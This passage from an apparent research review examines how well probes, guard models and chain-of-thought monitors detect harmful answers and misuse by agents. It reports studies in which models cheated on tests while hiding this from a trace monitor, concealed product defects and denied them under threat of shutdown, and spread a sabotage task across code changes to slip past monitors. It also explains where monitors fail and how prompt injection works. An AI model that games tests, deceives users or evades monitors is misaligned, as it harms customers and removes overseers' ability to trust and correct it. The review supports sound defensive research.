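Here f estimates whether harmful text will begin within the next few tokens, c measures signs that the answer is safe and supportive, and r measures how far the activations have moved from those of a safe answer to the same kind of request. The weights α and β are positive. The monitor raises an alarm when a running average of g crosses a threshold. It has 387 trainable parameters and slowed generation by 2.3%, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a streaming guard model.

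The monitor had a higher AUROC than the guard models it was tested against. On a set of unsafe dialogues, it scored 0.714 or 0.718, depending on which model's activations it read, and the best guard scored 0.686. On harmful advice, its better score was 0.858, compared with 0.822. These scores were taken at the end of the answer, so they suggest that activations help a monitor judge a complete answer, but they don't measure how well it predicts harm before the answer is written.

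A separate test measured how early the monitor raises an alarm. On direct harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, it raised one within eight tokens for 57.5% of the requests and within 64 tokens for 64.4%. Three guard models reached 11% to 22% within 64 tokens. This gap may overstate the monitor's advantage, because nobody labelled the answers. Qwen3-8B rarely gave harmful answers in Wang and colleagues' data, and if it mostly refused here too, many of the alarms interrupted refusals. About nine in ten of the alarms came within the first eight tokens, so the monitor may have been reacting to the request. The researchers also let their own monitor raise alarms on up to 10% of safe cases in a calibration set, while the guards kept their default thresholds.

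*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this question using text alone. Its dataset contains 41,944 answers from seven models to about 6,000 shared prompts, and 3.66% of the answers were harmful. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. So knowing that a request is harmful isn't enough to predict whether the answer will be harmful, because models respond differently to the same request.

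Five classifiers trained on complete answers were tested on the request with only the first part of the answer. With 30% of the answer, they reached about 85% to 95% of the area under the precision-recall curve that they reached with the whole answer. The best, a retrained Llama Guard, scored 0.05 with the request alone, about 0.78 with 30% of the answer, and 0.885 with all of it.

The first few words are often enough to tell a refusal from an offer to help. But in Li and colleagues' study of streaming monitors, the first 30% of a harmful answer may already contain some of the harm, so the monitors may partly be detecting harm rather than predicting it. They were most accurate on complete answers, so stopping early saved time and reduced exposure to harmful text but made them less accurate.

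### Why researchers want to read the reasoning

Probes need access to the model's activations, and people can't easily check what a probe has detected. A reasoning trace is in ordinary language, so people can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, gives two reasons why reading the trace may work.

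One argument that harm can be predicted from a model's written reasoning comes from how transformers, the usual kind of language model, are built. Within a single step, information passes only from earlier layers of the network to later ones. The model can feed a result back into the early layers only by writing a token and reading it again, so a calculation with enough sequential steps must pass through the written text. If serious harm requires long reasoning, as planning sabotage without being caught probably does, some of that reasoning has to appear in the text.

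The other reason is that models often write down their intentions even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces before misbehaving.

A trace can also reveal a plan before it contains anything dangerous. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels individual sentences in harmful traces, and one of its categories covers sentences that divide a harmful task into stages without explaining any of them. Such a sentence adds no dangerous information, so a filter for dangerous instructions would have no basis for blocking it, but it would be a clear warning sign for a monitor that checks for intentions.

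However, the argument from architecture implies only that some reasoning must appear in the trace, and the harmful part could stay in the activations. Many harmful acts also need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that a clean trace isn't strong evidence of safety when the task doesn't require the model to think in writing.

Traces can also contradict what the model goes on to do. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the model writes in its trace that the request is illegal and that it shouldn't help, then gives harmful instructions. The Anthropic researchers who studied rhymes found a different mismatch. When a user suggested an answer to a maths problem too hard for the model, it worked backwards from the suggestion and presented the result as a calculation.

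### What training does to the trace

Training can make traces less informative. Korbak and colleagues list several possible causes, including rewards for short traces, training directly on the trace to make it look acceptable, and new architectures that reason without writing out their steps. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects and tried to reverse them.

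In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write programs that pass the visible tests and to keep its reasoning trace from alarming a monitor. The model cheated on 86% of its programs, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. In another experiment, a customer-service model learned from documents to hide product defects. The documents also described a monitor that reads traces and a threat to shut the model down. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, but the model's traces still became less open. The model denied the defect in 56% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 40% of the denials.

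The remedy rewards traces that make the answer easier to predict. For a request x, the model writes several traces, each followed by an answer. The reward for a trace z with answer o is

r = (1/|o|) · [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)],

where |o| is the length of the answer in tokens and p̄ is the average probability of that answer over all the traces for the request. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four traces, the trace would tell a reader nothing about it and the reward would be 0.

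The training focuses on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model for changing which answers follow a given trace, which discourages it from inventing a private code. It uses no safety labels or feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

After this training, the share of cheating programs fell to 27%, and the monitor caught 37% of those. Its false-positive rate was 3.9%, up from 2.9%. The customer-service model denied the defect 25% of the time, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

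Anwar and colleagues also trained a previously undamaged model. They repeated the prefix test from Chan and colleagues on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, giving the trace to a language model and the activations to a probe. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on safe answers and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Benchmark | Unsafe answers, before and after | Trace monitor, before and after | Probe, before and after |
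|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7%, 19.0% | 63.8%, 74.6% | 71.4%, 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1%, 22.4% | 68.1%, 73.4% | 74.1%, 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9%, 22.8% | 64.5%, 69.8% | 68.5%, 73.6% |

SORRY-Bench gives the cleanest comparison because the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, and both monitors gained about five points on it. The researchers attributed part of the improvement to fewer misleading traces. Before the training, the model more often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then didn't carry it out.

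The probe still did better than the trace monitor on every benchmark. On HarmBench, though, the trace monitor was more accurate after the training than the probe had been before the training. The advantage of activations over text therefore depends partly on the model's training, and it may change as models improve. Anwar and colleagues note that recent frontier models can do more without written reasoning, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon usually reasons openly but can leave information out of its trace when told to.

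### Who decided which answers were harmful

All these results depend on someone or something labelling the answers, and the studies did this in different ways.

| Study | Earliest point tested | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Before the trace | The benchmarks' automatic judges, reading the answer |
| Wang and colleagues | First token of the answer | Three language models, reading the complete answer |
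| Mishra and colleagues | Before the answer | One language model, reading the complete answer, with a check by two people |
| Anwar and colleagues, safety benchmarks | Partway through the trace | The benchmarks' automatic judges, reading the answer |
| Anwar and colleagues, programs | End of the trace | Hidden tests that run the program |
| *AERIC*, AUROC | End of the answer | Labels supplied with the datasets |
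| *AERIC*, early alarms | Within eight tokens | None |

In most of these studies, a judge decides what counts as harmful by looking at the finished answer. Like the image detector studies, they show that an early monitor can predict the judge's verdict, but not that a filter on the finished answer would have missed the harm.

The problem is clearest in Wang and colleagues' study. They kept an answer only if all three judges agreed on it, then compared their method with the same three judges, who were shown only ten tokens. Each judge would have scored 100% with the complete answer, so the comparison measures how much the judges' scores fall when most of the answer is missing. Keeping only unanimous cases also removed every answer on which one judge missed harm that another caught, which are the cases where an early monitor might have helped.

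The labels are uncertain too. Two people checked 1,050 answers for Mishra and colleagues, and one marked 103 as harmful while the other marked 161. Two of the other studies differ more, though both tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on StrongReject. Anwar and colleagues found that 31% of the answers were unsafe, while Chan and colleagues' results imply about 77%. They report a precision-recall area of 22.7 for a classifier that guesses, which equals the percentage of answers in the class it is looking for, in this case safe answers. The two groups didn't sample the answers in exactly the same way, but a difference this large makes it hard to know what either probe was predicting.

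Changing the label can make a result disappear. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the AUROC for early prediction of correctness fell to 0.523, close to guessing, when the label came from the first final answer the model gave.

### A test that could show what filters miss

Let H = 1 if an answer is harmful by some independent standard, F = 1 if the filter flags the finished answer, and M = 1 if the early monitor raises an alarm. Most of these studies estimate how often M = 1 among the answers that a judge called harmful. The monitoring claim depends on a different quantity,

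P(M = 1 | H = 1, F = 0),

the share of the filter's misses that the early monitor catches. If one judge supplies both H and F, there are no misses to count.

Measuring this requires harm labels that don't depend on any of the monitors being compared. The labels could come from experts who see the request, the trace and the consequences, or from an outcome that a computer can check. Researchers would then run an exchange classifier on every finished answer and the early monitor on every trace, and look at the harmful answers that the classifier missed.

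Suppose there are 1,000 harmful answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the exchange classifier catches 900 of them and a probe halfway through the trace catches 850. If those 850 include 60 of the 100 that the classifier missed, the two together catch 960, so the probe is useful even though it catches fewer on its own.

That comparison is still unfair, because the two monitors together may flag up to 2% of harmless answers. The researchers should also lower the classifier's threshold until it flags 2% on its own. If it then catches 930, the probe has added at most 30 answers, not 60.

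A further control would test whether reading the trace early improves detection. A classifier could read the request, the trace and the answer together after the model has finished. If it catches the same extra cases as a monitor that reads the trace early, the advantage comes from seeing the trace rather than from reading it early. The early monitor would still save time and could stop the answer before a user sees it.

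The programming experiment by Anwar and colleagues already has part of this design. Hidden tests, rather than a reader's opinion, determine which programs cheat, and the monitor reads only the trace. Running an exchange classifier on the same finished programs, at the same false-positive rate, would show how much of the cheating is visible only in the reasoning.

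## Do monitors of internal states also read the surface?

A probe reads activations instead of text, but activations carry information about the text's topic, phrasing and format. A probe could therefore rely on these surface features, as do the filters that researchers hope it will improve on.

A linear probe computes a score

s = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. Suppose all the harmful examples are commands about weapons or fraud, and all the harmless ones are questions about cooking or history. A probe that detects commands would fit these examples as well as one that detects harmful aims, and nothing in the data favours the second.

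Testing a monitor on more examples from its training source doesn't reveal whether it relies on surface wording, because that shortcut works there too. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small networks on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and reported F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three collections of safety data. Each network had less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model and ran in under a millisecond. They conclude that the model already represents harm in a form that simple classifiers can use. But they trained and tested each network on examples from the same collection, and they didn't compare it with a classifier that only counts words. They also left out the adversarial prompts from the collection that gave the 99% score, so that score covers only plainly worded requests.

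### Swapping the content and keeping the phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made both missing comparisons. They trained probes on the last-token activations of seven models. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test requests came from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which learns how often words and short phrases appear in harmful and harmless requests, was 84% to 100% accurate and usually above 95%.

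The probes did much worse on new datasets. Wang and colleagues trained them on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and on one of two sets of harmful requests. The probes caught 0% to 43% of the requests in two other harmful sets, HarmBench and AdvBench. They still passed 79% to 95% of the harmless requests in a new instruction set. These figures use each probe's own threshold, so they don't show whether the probes ranked the new requests badly or only had the threshold in the wrong place.

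To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each request but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On three models, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their meaning, the probes flagged at most 17%, which shows that the phrasing alone had caused most of the false alarms.

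Alarming words also led the probes to flag harmless prompts. The XSTest dataset has 250 harmless prompts that contain such words, for example one about killing a computer process, and 200 harmful counterparts. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts.

The swapped requests are a severe test, and some are odd sentences, because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound like the original words. Wang and colleagues also rephrased only harmless requests, so their experiment shows that phrasing can trigger a false alarm, but not that rephrasing can hide a harmful request. Karne's tests of indirect requests are better evidence that it can, and the weakness appeared in probes as well as guard models.

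When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were harmful, three of them classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests correctly, and almost all the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes fail to extract this knowledge. However, the harmless requests in this test were ordinary instructions, and the models might have made some of the same mistakes on the swapped requests or on XSTest.

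### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes on unfamiliar datasets at a larger scale, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin trained each probe on 17 of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in an ordinary test to 0.912. Across four models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. This is much milder than the collapse in the previous study, probably because the training data were more varied and AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

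A separate classifier could also identify which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, based on the activations. Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label those prompts correctly by recognising their source. But this can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

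Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. They changed accuracy on the held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One remedy removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the datasets, which raised recall by 21 points on one dataset and cut it by 34 on another. Information about a prompt's source seems to share some directions with information about its harmfulness, so removing the first damages the second.

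Even so, the probe caught 60% of jailbreaks, while Llama Guard, a text-based guard, caught 29%. Their false-positive rates were 3.7% and 3.0%, respectively. Llama Guard did better on plain harmful requests, catching 97% to the probe's 65%.

Small changes to the text may also affect probes. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examines how ordinary typos break them, starting with a probe that has an AUROC of 0.998 on clean text.

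### Same topic, different request

Legitimate work often concerns the same material as harmful requests. A security analyst studying malware uses much of the same vocabulary as someone who wants to spread it. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, therefore built 450 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every one by hand.

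The main probe used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. Its weights were the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95 of another 100 harmful requests scored above it. He then applied the weights and the threshold unchanged to the pairs. The table gives the results for the main set of 70 pairs. The broad test compares other AdvBench requests with the harmless half of XSTest.

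| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The broad test is easy. Two classifiers that used only words or short character sequences scored 0.976 and 0.987 on it, but fell to 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, close to guessing. The probes had learned something that these classifiers hadn't, but not enough to separate the two kinds of request.

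Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while Schwarz's blocked at most 1.2%, but the two studies used different training data, layers and thresholds. At the same thresholds he used on XSTest, Schwarz's probes had a false-positive rate of at least 69% on the pairs, so a low rate on one set of alarming but harmless prompts is little evidence of a low rate on another.

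The evidence from the pairs has weaknesses. Schwarz was the only human who reviewed them. An AI judge agreed with 94% of the individual labels, but it rated the two requests as having the same form only 72% of the time, so some of the difference in scores could reflect form. Two of the five models were community versions whose makers had altered how the models refuse requests.

### Why good ranking may leave no usable threshold

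In 83% to 93% of the 70 pairs, depending on the model, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. This does not establish that the scores are good enough for a filter, which has to compare every request with the same threshold.

Suppose a probe's score is the sum of a part that depends on the topic and a smaller part that depends on what the user wants to do.

| Request | Topic | Action | Score |
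|---|---|---|---|
| Poison a neighbour's dog | 8 | +1 | 9 |
| Treat a poisoned dog | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Write a fake restaurant review | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| Spot a fake restaurant review | 4 | −1 | 3 |

Both requests in a pair have the same topic part, so the harmful one always scores higher and pair ranking is perfect. But across pairs, the request to write a fake review scores lower than the request to treat a dog, so only three of the four comparisons are correct and AUROC is 0.75.

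No threshold separates the two harmful requests from the two harmless ones. A threshold of 4 catches both harmful requests but also blocks the dog's treatment, while a threshold of 8 blocks nothing harmless but misses the fake review. The developers might instead have set the threshold on broad data, where ordinary harmless requests, such as recipes, score about 0. A threshold of 2 would work perfectly on those data, but it would flag all four requests here.

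To check whether a better threshold would solve the problem, Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the two error rates, the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests blocked, was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Across five models, probes fitted to the same 200 training requests by three other methods blocked 0% to 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. On Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, logistic regression caught 35 of the 70 harmful requests and blocked one harmless partner, while the original probe had caught 66 and blocked 57. A filter that catches half of the harmful requests with few false alarms could be useful as one layer among several, though not as the only defence.

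### What better training data recover

Probes that Schwarz trained on the pairs themselves separated the held-out pairs well in all three models he tested, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995. Probes trained on the main 70 pairs also scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two other groups of pairs. The activations therefore contained information that could separate the requests, but the original probes had not learned to use it.

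However, this doesn't show that the retrained probes recognise harm. Word-based classifiers trained on the same pairs reached about 0.955. In another analysis, adding activation scores to a text-based prediction didn't measurably improve it. The legitimate requests may share a vocabulary of analysis and prevention that both kinds of classifier can learn.

Training probes on broader data may also help, even if the data doesn't include the pairs. Schwarz fitted two more elaborate probes to about 3,000 requests in 43 categories and set their thresholds on a separate part of that collection. On the main pairs, the probes caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of harmless ones. On the other three groups of pairs, they caught 56% to 91% and blocked 5% to 14%. The improvement is large, but its cause is uncertain because he changed the data, the method and the request format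 together. The figures may also be optimistic, since he chose these two methods because they had already ranked the pairs well.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) partly answers the claim that probes only detect words. He trained probes on XSTest, where similar alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. Each test used prompt types absent from training, so the probe couldn't memorise what a particular word meant. On four base models, the probes scored AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters.

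The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate collection that includes harmless prompts designed to sound harmful. The probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but some of these apparent errors may be disputable because OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process.

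Thresholds again failed to carry over between datasets, since one that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The probes still worked well when Tsatsos applied them to reasoning models made by training the same base models on text written by a stronger model (distillation). AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011.

Whether a probe of a model's internal states outperforms a word-based classifier depends heavily on the dataset. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe of a small Llama model on ten datasets at a time and tested it on an eleventh. On average across the eleven, the probe and a word-based classifier both scored 0.728. The probe did much better on a dataset about compliance with regulations (0.783 to 0.523) and much worse on one of legal questions (0.549 to 0.865).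 A word-based classifier trained on the compliance dataset itself scored 0.896, so that dataset contains word cues, but they differ from those in the other datasets.

### Combining evidence and choosing where to read

Training data don't explain every false alarm. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that earlier probes still raised false alarms on technical terms even though their training data included many harmless conversations in the same fields. A streaming probe scores each token, and they blame the usual way of combining those scores, which gives most of the weight to the few highest.

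Their method first averages the token scores z over windows of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

It then scores the exchange by averaging the K highest window scores, with K usually set to 8. Suppose a chemist's harmless question contains one alarming term and has window scores of 6, −2, −2 and −3, while a harmful exchange has scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3. Taking the maximum would rank the harmless question higher, at 6 against 4. With K = 3, the harmless question scores 0.67 and the harmful exchange scores 3.67.

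In practice the windows overlap, so one alarming token can raise the scores of up to 16 of them, and the eight highest may all contain it. The method also penalizes the probe during training when its scores vary widely within a harmless exchange, which encourages it not to react sharply to single terms. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges tended to make detection worse, because real evidence of harm may be spread over separate parts of a conversation.

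He and colleagues report that recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55% compared with earlier streaming probes. Gains were smaller on broader datasets outside biology and chemistry. The method still makes more mistakes on long conversations between experts, where technical terms appear throughout and the evidence looks consistent even though the conversation is harmless.

Changing where the probe reads can also help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the model's answer. On datasets not used in training, the instruction raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B.

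The names of the classes hardly mattered. Asking Llama to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining either, gave a gain of 3.6 points, while adding an unrelated fact gave none. Asking the model to classify a message seems to make it arrange information about the message in a way a probe can use more easily. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe then reads harmfulness itself.

### Faults of training and faults of reading

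Most of the errors above, such as reactions to phrasing, trigger words and a dataset's origin, come from the training data, and better-chosen examples reduce them without changing the probe's input. The guard models' mistakes with refusal sentences probably came from their training data too.

Sadhu and colleagues found another fault that text-based and activation-based monitors share. They tested whether detectors of rule violations use the rule. For example, keeping personal data for 400 days violates a rule that a company must delete it within 90 days, but a different rule might allow it. The detectors' accuracy stayed the same when the researchers deleted the rule or replaced it with another. One guard model could identify the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when they swapped that clause for a permissive one.

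Some guard models never receive the rule, so they couldn't have used it. For the others, and for probes, the difficulty is combining two pieces of information, the rule and the behavior it applies to. Suppose one rule requires companies to delete records within 90 days and another requires them to keep records for at least a year. A company that deletes its records after 60 days follows the first rule but breaks the second, and one that keeps them for 400 days follows the second but breaks the first.

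| | Deleted after 60 days | Kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Allowed | Violation |
| Keep for at least a year | Violation | Allowed |

If a detector's score is only a number for the rule plus a number for the case, the scores of the two violations add up to the same total as the scores of the two allowed cases, so no threshold can separate the violations from the allowed cases. The detector also needs a signal for the combination of rule and case. Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark that crosses rules and cases this way, and all the fast detectors they tested failed on it, whether they read text or activations. More computation at the time of judgment did help, since a model that reasoned step by step before giving its verdict did not fail.

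Reading activations has an advantage when the model has worked out something that isn't plain in the text. He and colleagues tested a probe on messages in simple letter codes. When the model couldn't read the codes, the probe's AUROC was about 0.60. After they fine-tuned the model to understand them, the same probe reached up to 0.989 without retraining, close to its 0.999 on plain text. The written characters hadn't changed, so the probe must have been using the model's decoding of them. This fits the argument that probes can save a monitor computation, although the codes were far simpler than time-lock puzzles. The result doesn't show whether the probe recognised harmful aims or only dangerous topics, since decoding would reveal both.

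Probes have other limits. Like a text filter, a probe can't verify a user's claim to be a security analyst. Developers or attackers can also train a model so that probes work less well on it.

Many of these experiments, including Schwarz's main tests and those of Wang, Fomin and Tsatsos, tested requests rather than answers, so they are closer to comparisons with input filters. A probe may also correctly flag a harmful request that the model then refuses. In a small test, Schwarz monitored activations from the beginning of the model's answer. The monitor caught 90% to 99% of the harmful requests in the main pairs, but it also blocked 46% to 74% of their harmless partners and 63% to 70% of the harmless XSTest prompts. This test used a different method and a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show that answers are harder to judge than requests.

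A study by He and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison for answers, because its probe and its text classifier, a fine-tuned language model, both judged whole exchanges. The study scored them with a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates and has a maximum of 100%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe and the classifier were almost equal on biology, at 82.2% and 82.4%. The probe did better on chemistry, at 76.3% against 66.4%, and worse on a broader set of high-stakes conversations, at 66.5% against 74.0%. Neither was consistently more accurate, but the probe added about 262,000 parameters and the classifier about 90 million.

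## Agents: harmful plans made of harmless-looking steps

Most of the monitors described so far judge one request or one answer. An agent may take dozens of actions for a single task, and each can be acceptable even if the sequence is not.

*SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer through its screen, turns this into a formal condition. Let I be the user's instruction and o₁, …, oₙ the screens the agent encounters. A careful human reader must judge that

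harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, but harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

Suppose an agent is ordering lunch for a colleague. One screen mentions the colleague's nut allergy, and another, in a different application, lists nuts among a dish's ingredients. Neither screen is alarming on its own, but confirming the order would cause harm. To avoid this, the agent has to connect the allergy with the ingredients. Every task in *SEAM* also has a harmless version in which one fact about the object is changed, for example so that the dish contains no nuts. A monitor that flagged every order would fail on these versions.

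### Three checks on one private file

Suppose an office agent copies a payroll file to a temporary folder, compresses it and emails the archive to an outside address. Office workers do each of these things every day for good reasons. A monitor could check the agent in three ways.

| Check | What it reads | What it can know | What it can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action alone | "Send archive.zip to this address" | A file is leaving the company | What the archive contains |
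| The accumulated history | All the actions so far and their results | The archive contains payroll data | Whether the recipient has a right to the data |
| The plan before execution | The list of intended steps | The agent intends to send payroll data outside | Whether the agent will follow the list, and what it will come across on the way |

Checking the agent's earlier steps can reduce false alarms, as some invented figures show. In 10,000 sessions, the agent emails an archive outside the company 500 times and copies the payroll file 200 times. It does both in 12 sessions, nine of which are thefts. Flagging every outgoing archive catches all nine thefts but raises 491 false alarms. Flagging only the sessions where the agent also copied the payroll file still catches all nine, with three false alarms.

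Those three steps might be a theft or the monthly transfer to the company's accountant. To tell them apart, the monitor needs information from outside the session, such as a list of approved recipients.

### What the history adds

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* has the most direct comparison of the first two checks. Its main tasks come from DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset in which Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues split harmful agent tasks into series of innocent-looking requests. There are 582 harmful series, with three to 13 requests each, and 583 harmless ones. In the benchmark, the language model Gemma 4 played the agent and made up its tools' replies, so the agent never touched a real system.

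They then used the same model as a monitor, varying its instructions and the amount of text it was given, and had it rate suspicion from 1 to 10. They measured recall with each monitor allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless series.

| What the monitor read | What it judged | AUROC | Recall | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current action | That action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
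| The whole history | The tasks taken together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole history | The current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotes that a first pass picked from the history | How suspicious the agent is | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Two of these monitors judged the agent's current action whenever it wrote a message, one from that action alone and the other using the whole history as well. Adding the history cut the number of harmful series that got through from about 126 to about 33. Both monitors ran at the same moments, so the gain came from reading more steps together, not from reading earlier.

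Still, 78.4% is a high score for a monitor that reads one action at a time, which suggests that many of the steps looked harmful on their own. The researchers found that the agent often took a clearly harmful action several requests before it completed the goal. In tasks that met the strict condition in *SEAM*, a monitor of single actions would have much less evidence to use, and the history of earlier actions might matter more.

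More history doesn't help if the monitor is judging the wrong thing. The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The agent obeys the instruction in the harmful transcripts and ignores it in the harmless ones, so both contain the same malicious text. The monitor that judged the tasks as a whole had an AUROC of 0.521, close to guessing, while the one that judged the agent's current action scored 0.985, although both could read the whole history.

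*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* also cites two 2026 studies of agents that may sabotage their own operators. In one, monitors often did better when shown less. In the other, an agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Monitors that just read more history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked the suspicious signs as they built up caught the agent.

### Flags that come too early

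The last column of the table measures timing. For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts a fraudulent email asking employees for their passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending the email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between those two messages.

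By this measure, the best monitor succeeded on only half of the harmful series, and nearly all the failures were flags that came too early. The researchers examined 21 early flags, which were often on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had happened.

Flagging an agent early is a problem if it would never have done the harm, though a provider may not mind stopping a thief too soon. To test how monitors handle agents that back out, the researchers copied the beginnings of harmful transcripts and had the model write a refusal at the point where the agent would have committed to something harmful. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. Because the model was told to refuse, the test doesn't measure how often a real agent would back out. It does show that these monitors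 respond partly to how bad a conversation sounds, regardless of what the agent does.

The timing scores are less certain than the recall figures. A language model marked where the harm began, and a second model that marked 40 of the transcripts chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The researchers also used the test data to pick the best thresholds. With thresholds fixed beforehand, Gemma's timing scores on these tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

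### Checking the plan

A plan monitor could stop the payroll theft before the agent copies anything. *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Safiron, which reads the agent's planned tool calls and outputs a verdict, a risk type and a short explanation.

Real harmful plans are scarce, so Huang and colleagues made their own. Language models wrote harmless plans and then introduced a risk in one of four ways:

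- changing a single step
- replacing several consecutive steps
- abandoning the original task partway through for a harmful one
- replacing steps in the middle but keeping the original last step, so that the task seems to end normally

The researchers trained Safiron, a model with about eight billion parameters, on plans like these. The test set, Pre-Exec Bench, has 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. Three people reviewed each pair of plans, and the researchers kept only the pairs that all three approved.

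The table shows some of the results. The paper doesn't list false-positive rates, but they can be calculated from the overall accuracy and the share of risky plans caught.

| Model | Accuracy | Risky plans caught | Harmless plans flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 82.2% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 60.2% | 31% |
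| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | 7% |

GPT-5 was barely more accurate than a monitor that flags every plan, which would be 40.1% accurate. These general models are all from 2025 or earlier and had no training on what the researchers counted as a risk, while Safiron had learned from plans with the same four kinds of alteration as the test. The training and test data weren't fully separate either, because the best filter the researchers found for their training data had learned from reviewers' decisions about which benchmark plans to keep.

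A false-positive rate of 7% would also be high in practice. If one plan in 1,000 were risky, Safiron would stop about 69 harmless plans for every risky one it caught.

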